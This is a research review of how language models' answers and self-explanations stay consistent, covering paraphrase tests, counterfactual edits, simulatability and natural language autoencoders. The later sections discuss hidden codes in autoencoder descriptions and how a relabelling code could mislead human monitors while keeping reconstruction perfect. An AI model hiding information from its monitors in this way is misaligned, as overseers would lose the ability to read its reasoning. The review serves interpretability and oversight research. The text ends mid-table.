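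Accuracy depended heavily on the type of reformulation. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the new version correctly in 98.7% of cases when the new version used the passive voice. This fell to 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for contrapositives, which turn "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A model can fail on a double negative about cats because it has trouble with negation, even if it has no doubt that cats are mammals and is not hiding what it believes.

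More reasoning removed some contradictions and created others. GPT-5.4's pass rate on nested negation rose from 50% to 94%, but its pass rate on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions.

### When a model approves its own work

Many automated systems rely on a model to review its own writing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested ten leading models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction, to see whether a model applied each concept the same way when writing and when judging. In one of the 12 tests, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, then tried to answer the new question. The researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

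They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on ordinary medical questions, they found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

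The result is weaker than it may sound, for three reasons:

- It holds between models and not within them. Once the researchers accounted for which model had answered, knowing that it was especially consistent about a concept did not help to predict its mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The comparison therefore rests on differences between only ten models.
- It depends heavily on one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Leaving out this test weakened the link substantially.
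- The researchers could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves almost anything would seem consistent whenever the expected verdict was approval, and might also accept incomplete medical advice.

Even so, the study is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, because a model that approves its own flawed work gives a reviewer no sign of the flaws.

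### Should developers train models to be consistent?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model's consistent answers should be more likely to be true. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss problems that appear only when answers are compared. In their example, a model agrees with one user who suggests that the flavouring MSG is safe and with another who suggests that it is harmful. Each reply may look reasonable by itself.

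Their proposal adds a term to the training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

Here θ is the model's weights and L is the ordinary objective. φ is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't, E is the average over groups, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The researchers argue that judging whether two answers conflict is usually easier for a model than writing consistent answers, and that this training often needs no outside source of truth.

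If a model says both that MSG is safe and that it is harmful, at least one answer must be wrong, so training has a real error to remove. The main difficulty is that φ is 0 whichever answer the model settles on. If it settles on the false one, its answers become consistent and repeated questioning can no longer expose the error.

Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy φ with answers so cautious that they never conflict, so they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training. They also accept that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty. But they argue that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably would be easier to oversee, and that deception would be harder to keep up across many related questions. They did not test either claim.

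*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* provides some experimental evidence. The researchers trained models to favour the answers that they themselves judged correct. Comparing the two directly is misleading, because a model asked for a noble gas will name helium far more often than oganesson, although both are right. The researchers therefore corrected for how common an answer is. One version of the corrected score is

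log P(answer | asked for a correct answer) − log P(answer | asked for an incorrect answer)

The model was trained to make this score rank answers in the same order as its own judgements. Training also used some answers labelled right or wrong. The table shows how well the models' scores for writing an answer separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the better result from two versions of the method.

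| Task and model | Before training | Labelled answers only | Only cases where writing and judging agreed | Alignment with judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Gemma-2-9b | 78.2 | 74.4 | 58.7 | 85.1 |
| Following instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 79.6 |
| Python code, Gemma-4-31b | 72.9 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Python code, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 88.9 |
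| Members of a category, Gemma-2-9b | 81.2 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 92.5 |
| Members of a category, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 88.2 |

Alignment beat training on labels alone in five of the six cases. Training only on examples where writing and judging already agreed did worse than alignment in five cases, and in one it left the model far worse than before. One possible reason is that these examples include mistakes common to both writing and judging, which the training then reinforces.

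The researchers chose tasks on which the models judged answers better than they wrote them. Consistency improved accuracy on these tasks because the training moved the weaker ability towards the stronger one. If a model judged answers less accurately than it wrote them, the same method could make its answers worse. The experiments also scored prepared sets of answers, so they did not show whether the answers the models would actually give had improved.

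## Can a model say what would change its own answer?

Agreement among a model's answers does not show what produced them. An explanation is a claim about what produced an answer, and researchers call it faithful if the claim is correct. A tester can check some explanations by changing the input. If a model attributes its verdict on a film review to the word "dull", replacing that word should change the verdict.

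Researchers had mostly used this kind of check on explanations from separate algorithms. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) adapted it to explanations that language models write about their own answers, and later studies build on their version.

### Editing a text to flip the answer

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, illustrate the check with a film review:

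1. The model reads "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" and classifies it as negative.
2. The researchers ask for a minimal edit that would make the classification positive. The model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
3. In a fresh context, the model classifies the edited review. It answers "positive", so the edit passes.

The edited review is a counterfactual explanation, because it shows a change that is supposed to produce a different answer. The check is also a round trip, in which the model turns a target answer into a text and then tries to recover the answer from that text.

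Madsen and colleagues also tested two variants. In the attribution variant, the model lists the words needed to determine the sentiment, and the tester blanks them out. In the redaction variant, the model blanks them out itself. Either explanation passes if the model, in a new session, answers that the sentiment is unknown. A model could pass the redaction test by blanking out the whole text, but the researchers did not observe this.

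Madsen and colleagues tried all three versions on five Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama2-70B's edits worked well only on film reviews, while its lists of important words worked on two of the other three tasks but not on film reviews. They conclude that people should not generally trust such explanations. They add that a failure does not prove that a model is unable to explain itself, because a different prompt might have succeeded.

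The last step needs a fresh context, as *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) showed with seven models. When the earlier conversation stayed in the context, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 67% to 99% on one task and fell from 90% to 77% on another.

Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time on mathematics problems. In one example, a model correctly answered 16 and then had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, but the model answered 26.

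### Finding the smallest edit

If a model rewrites a hostile review as a glowing one, almost any competent classifier would change its label from negative to positive. The model may be relying only on what positive reviews generally look like. Finding the smallest edit that changes its own answer is harder, because the model has to predict where that change happens.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three prediction tasks. The models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned over $50,000, a house's size and numbers of rooms and floors to predict whether it cost over $1.5 million, and a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease. Each task had only between 1,600 and about 1,920 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect every model's answer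 to every input and find the exact smallest change that would flip each answer.

When the prompt asked only for an edit that would change the answer, the models usually succeeded but changed far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but on average it overshot the nearest successful edit by 16% of the greatest possible distance on incomes, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When o3 had to move its answer for a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases.

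When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models tended to change too little, and their average success rate on incomes fell from 97% to 36%. The successful edits were much closer to the minimum, but across all models and tasks only 14.9% of edits were the smallest possible, compared with 2.9% without the instruction. The table shows these exact matches and how often each model could pick which of four houses was closest to a given one.

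| Model | Incomes | House prices | Heart disease | Picked the closest house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 72.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% | 100% |

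The last column shows that difficulty in comparing distances cannot explain all the failures. Unstable answers cannot explain them all either. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under every wording.

Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces from the house-price task. The model compared distances competently but never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often treated the classifier as another system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that ordinary training gives models no incentive to learn how they would behave in a separate session.

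### Do larger models do better?

Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about large models. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether one follows from the other. The share of flipped answers rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The table shows eight of the models with the basic prompt. The third column shows how similar the edited review is to the original, from 0 (nothing remains) to 1 (identical).

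| Model | Reviews flipped | Closeness to original review | Sentence pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 0.50 | 22.4% |
| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 0.75 | 20.7% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 0.70 | 64.8% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 0.88 | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 0.61 | 52.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 0.73 | 80.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 0.78 | 93.7% |

The two studies seem to conflict, because Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits and their largest models still flipped most answers. But they measured how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Nobody could try every possible edit to a review. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" leaves most of the text intact but can change the review far more than is needed to flip the answer. Age and blood pressure, by contrast, change in small steps, so the model has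 to know the value at which its own answer would switch.

The two studies also disagree less about model size than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the later study's improvement on film reviews came below that size. Larger models are better at writing edits that work, but neither study shows that they know more precisely where their own answers change.

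A flip rate can mislead when it is reported without the size of the edits. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that smaller models often flipped their answers more reliably than larger ones. On one task, Mistral's 7B model succeeded 68% of the time and its 24B model 53%, but the smaller model's successful edits changed 32% of the text and the larger model's only 5%. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree substantially, as Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* when they compared one based on Madsen and colleagues' check with another.

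### Knowledge of the task or of oneself

Madsen and colleagues recognised that a model might pass without knowing anything about itself. If it imitates people well both when it classifies a text and when it edits one, the two steps will agree. They varied whether the prompt asked how "you" or "a human" would classify a text, and this made little difference to Llama2-70B's results. This is consistent with the model relying on general knowledge of the task, but it may also have been insensitive to the wording.

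In their basic prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues ask the model for an edit that would change the answer of "the classifier", without telling the model that it is explaining itself.

They also found that larger models' edits more often changed words that people had marked as evidence. They take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But a model that had learned only which words people consider important would produce the same pattern.

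Asking the model to list the important words before editing increased this overlap with people's choices. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also made the explanations less faithful. It did produce fewer flips than keeping the original classification in view during the edit, but averaged over the ten models, it produced slightly more than the basic prompt (59% against 58% for reviews and 67% against 66% for sentence pairs).

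Changing the answer is stronger evidence of self-knowledge when the model must find the smallest edit that does so. Suppose a model that knows where its own answer changes would flip it with an unrestricted edit 95% of the time, and a model that knows only the task would do so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a success is almost no evidence of self-knowledge. If the two models would find the exact smallest edit 80% and 15% of the time, the ratio is about 5.

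A tester could have other models write the edits to estimate how often general task knowledge is enough to change the model's answer. If their edits change the answer as often as the model's own edits do, the model has shown no special knowledge of itself.

### Training models to explain themselves

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) ruled out large edits by limiting most explanations to one word. They needed examples of good explanations to train on, so they blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured its influence on the model's answer:

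influence of w = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without w)

They then trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain their answers using the most influential word. Depending on the variant, the model had to name the word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would lead to a different answer. The models judged the sentiment of tweets, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news headlines.

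Training raised the success rate in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and variant. On tweets, the 13B model's rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking them out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing them. Training on the tasks' correct labels brought little or no improvement, so better classification does not explain the gains.

Some of these rates look low because many answers do not depend on any single word. In a sample of tweets, blanking out the most influential word changed the 7B model's answer only 34.2% of the time. The task has two possible answers, so if blanking out that word does not flip the answer, blanking out any other single word should not either. The highest possible success rate for naming words is therefore roughly 34%. After training, the 7B model reached 30.0% on other tweets.

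The improvement carried over to new tasks most reliably when models learned to name influential words. Training the 13B model to do this on tweets raised its success rate by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. The other two variants transferred poorly to new tasks. Training on one variant still often helped with the others, so a model that had learned to name influential words also became better at replacing them. When the researchers allowed explanations of any length, only naming kept its advantage at every word count.

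Although the training examples came from each model's own behaviour, the models may have learned which words matter to sentiment classifiers in general, rather than anything about themselves. Words such as "hate" and "love" would influence almost any classifier. Training a model on the words that influence a different model would help to separate the two possibilities. If it improved just as much, general knowledge about classifiers would probably explain the improvement.

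### Explanations that help others predict

An explanation in ordinary prose does not always specify an edit, but a tester can check whether it helps someone else predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study with the same lead author as the one on smallest edits, used five predictor models for this. A predictor saw a question, another model's answer and a second, similar question, and guessed how that model would answer the second one. It guessed once without the model's explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the improvement:

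gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

The normalized gain divides this by the greatest improvement possible:

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the normalized gain is about 35%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

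Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that the model would change its answer. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations improved a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The gains also depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions. Explanations helped human participants predict better too.

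### Whose explanation helps most?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
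|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The difference can arise when two models give the same answer for different reasons. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models' answers diverged. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

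Of these studies, this one answers the objection about task knowledge most directly, because a purely generic explanation would work equally well for any model that gave the same answer. But the effect is small. Explanations from another model family provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the useful information was not specific to the model.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged access. The comparison does not fully support this, because the other models were explaining their own answers, not the first model's. An outsider who had studied many of the first model's answers might have done better. Some models could also draw on their written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which had none, still showed a small advantage.

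Some explanations also mislead, which the averages don't show. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, although some might have been wrong without it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

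Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average normalized gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so its explanations made predictions worse.

Models can give misleading explanations without trying to conceal anything. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two questions differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers infer that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used complicated evidence, and were not hiding social bias.

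### Describing a concept learned as a new word

A model can explain its verdict on a review by drawing on what it has read about reviews. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had a model describe something it could not have read about. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each training prompt ended by asking for the kind of answer the new word named, and the example answers all shared a property, such as being wrong or one sentence long.

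The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, which they call self-verbalization. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". In plug-in evaluation, the researchers complete the round trip from learned behaviour to English and back by replacing the new word in the prompt with the model's description and checking whether it causes the same behaviour.

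The score is the share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples that the new prompt closes:

score = (result with new prompt − ordinary result) / (training examples − ordinary result)

A score above 100% means that the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples.

| Learned behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
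| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised the answers as an instruction. Gemma's answers could also display the behaviour they were supposed to describe. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based part of its summary on how often Gemma wrote "like". A good score can therefore reflect patterns Gemini found in Gemma's writing, as well as Gemma's knowledge of the word.

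Training started each new word from the embedding of an existing word, either "accurate" or "single", and Gemma's synonyms seem to partly describe that starting word rather than what training added. Its synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and its synonyms for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

Some strange synonyms still worked. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" partly passes the round trip, but a person given it as an explanation would probably not guess that it meant brevity.

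Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way. One open question is whether they do worse when a concept is less closely tied to particular words.

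## What does a model learn when it is trained to make the round trip succeed?

In the study of invented words, the researchers used a round trip to check descriptions after training. Developers can also train models on the round trip itself, rewarding them when the reconstruction is close to the original. Researchers call this objective cycle consistency. It needs no examples of correct intermediate versions, so it suits tasks that lack them. But it rewards anything that helps the reconstruction, including tricks the developers did not intend.

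CycleGAN, an image system from 2017, learned such a trick. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two further networks judged whether the results looked like real maps and photographs. The cycle loss measured how far each image was from its reconstruction:

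cycle loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. After training, the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even in details that the maps did not seem to contain. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the roof was plain grey on the map. Increasing the map's contrast revealed a faint pattern in areas that had looked empty.

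Photographs with different roof colours and tree positions can lead to the same map. If F had drawn only what real maps show, G could not have reliably recovered these details, and the cycle loss would have stayed high. If F had drawn them visibly, the result would not have looked like a map. F instead encoded them in a pattern too faint to notice, which kept the cycle loss low while the result still looked like a map. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph.

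Chu and colleagues confirmed this by damaging the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine pattern rather than the visible map. A good reconstruction was weak evidence about the map itself, as with false passes in translation.

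### Turning an activation into English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) applies cycle consistency to a language model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to three Claude models. The model under study, called the target model, stays unchanged. Two modified copies of it make the round trip:

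- The *verbalizer* receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
- The *reconstructor* reads only this description and produces an activation. It has only the layers up to the one that the original activation came from.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction from the description z:

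L = E[‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²]

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They then train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

This loss does not require readable English. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved, so the researchers added two safeguards. Before the main training, they trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and listed what a model would probably use to predict the next words. During the main training, a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from its earlier way of writing.

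Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Their descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the accuracy of a grader that read descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%.

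The verbalizer is a separate model, so a false description from it is not a false statement by the target model. The researchers suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly on a target model that would deceive, because training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation fully. A successful round trip is therefore evidence of how much information the text carries, and only indirect evidence about the target model's honesty or self-knowledge.

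### Enough detail to tell activations apart

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method and tested it on Qwen3-8B. To see how specific the descriptions were, Chalnev used the method to describe 1,000 activations and turn each description back into an activation. In 95.7% of cases, the reconstructed activation was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999.

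Chalnev then had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions about the source texts using only the descriptions. For comparison, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained for one question) answered using the activations. The table shows the accuracy for activations at the last position in each text.

| Question | Probe on the activation | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
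| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the word singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language result was close to chance even though the activations contained the answer. Chalnev suspected the cause was training only on English text, where naming the language does not help distinguish one activation from another. Retraining with several languages raised the score to 78.5%.

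The verbalizer also tended to keep the structure of a situation but change its details. For a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. When the target model read multiplication problems with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions contained the right answer, although a probe could recover the answer's first digit from the activation every time.

Chalnev also points out that even a correct answer in the description need not have been in the activation, because a verbalizer that recognises the problem from the activation could solve it while writing.

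### Testing for hidden codes

An NLA could hide information in its choice of words, much as CycleGAN hid it in images. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions reduced the FVE substantially, but those changes also removed information. The researchers conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes.

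These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they could miss one that changes what the words mean. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cow" for horses and "horse" for cows, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. A French translation would preserve the false claim, and the reconstructor could still decode it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score based only on the round trip can rule this out. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping the two animals. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor reverses it, the two changes cancel:

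(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbalizer) = reconstructor ∘ verbalizer

Every reconstruction is the same as before, but the descriptions would now mislead a person reading them. The proof shows only that a model using such a code can get a perfect score, not that training tends to produce such a code. The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, because it teaches both copies the ordinary meanings of words.

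Dingeto (2026) did find smaller codes in synthetic tests, reported in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto built stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the true content of every text was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor, the share of statements on the coded items that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their influence.

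Denamganaï applied the same idea to two NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The Gemma NLA's reconstructor recovered at least as much from the Qwen descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so this showed no sign of a private code. On the Gemma descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage over Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed a few conventions of its own.

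### Good reconstructions with false claims

The many errors in NLA descriptions can be explained without codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage did not name. This is a confabulation, a fluent claim that is related to the subject but false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

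The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, which made repetition a more practical guide.

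Dingeto replaced specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA with false alternatives instead of deleting them. This noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. Its reward rose because it merged and rearranged sentences, but a separate check found no increase in claims that mattered.

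Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much these autoencoders (NLAs) depend on their warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that they had asked Claude to make entirely false, though Claude usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
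|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims. One possible reason is that a few correct words were enough to reach that score. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possible reason is that the false claims varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

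Training removes words that carry no information. In another warm start, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because it was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

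### Do descriptions become less reliable as reconstruction improves?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions separately. One judge model answered questions using only the description, and another compared each claim in the description with the source text. In the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, between 76.3% and 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet the first judge picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

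In one example of this kind of error, the source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that a person's real name came next, but it gave three different invented names.

The researchers also trained NLAs for three open models and followed them through training. Better reconstruction went together with a higher index of defects, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. The index averages two ratios:

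index = ½ × (unsupported claims now / at the start + writing defects now / at the start)

These correlations may not be causal, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly. The index also gives equal weight to false claims and bad writing. Late in training, neither the share of claims that were unsupported nor the share of text containing them had risen by more than 11 percentage points, while writing defects had roughly doubled, so most of the index's rise probably came from worse writing. An unsupported claim could also be true if it describes what the target model plans to write next, which the text so far may not show.

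The rate of false claims stayed flat in Anthropic's results and worsened in these later studies. Both findings may be right, since Anthropic tested Claude models and the later studies tested much smaller open models. Better reconstruction did not reduce false claims in either case.

### The blind spot of point reconstruction

Lek and colleagues identified one reason why the usual reward can overlook useful information. Many activations may fit the same description, but the reconstructor has to return a single one. When both activations have length 1, the squared distance between the true activation H and a guess u is 2 − 2H·u. The lowest average error is therefore

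2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Any information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description earns no reward.

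Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

noisy copy = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate lies between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up and moves the estimate towards right, so the description now reduces the error.

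The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

In this formula, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ is log(a²/b²), which runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost none). Estimating the noise also gives an estimate of the activation, because subtracting the noise from the noisy copy leaves the activation. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores higher than an uninformative description by about log 2, or 0.69, which is the value of halving the possibilities.

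The table shows the share of unsupported or contradicted claims under each method.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained with the usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
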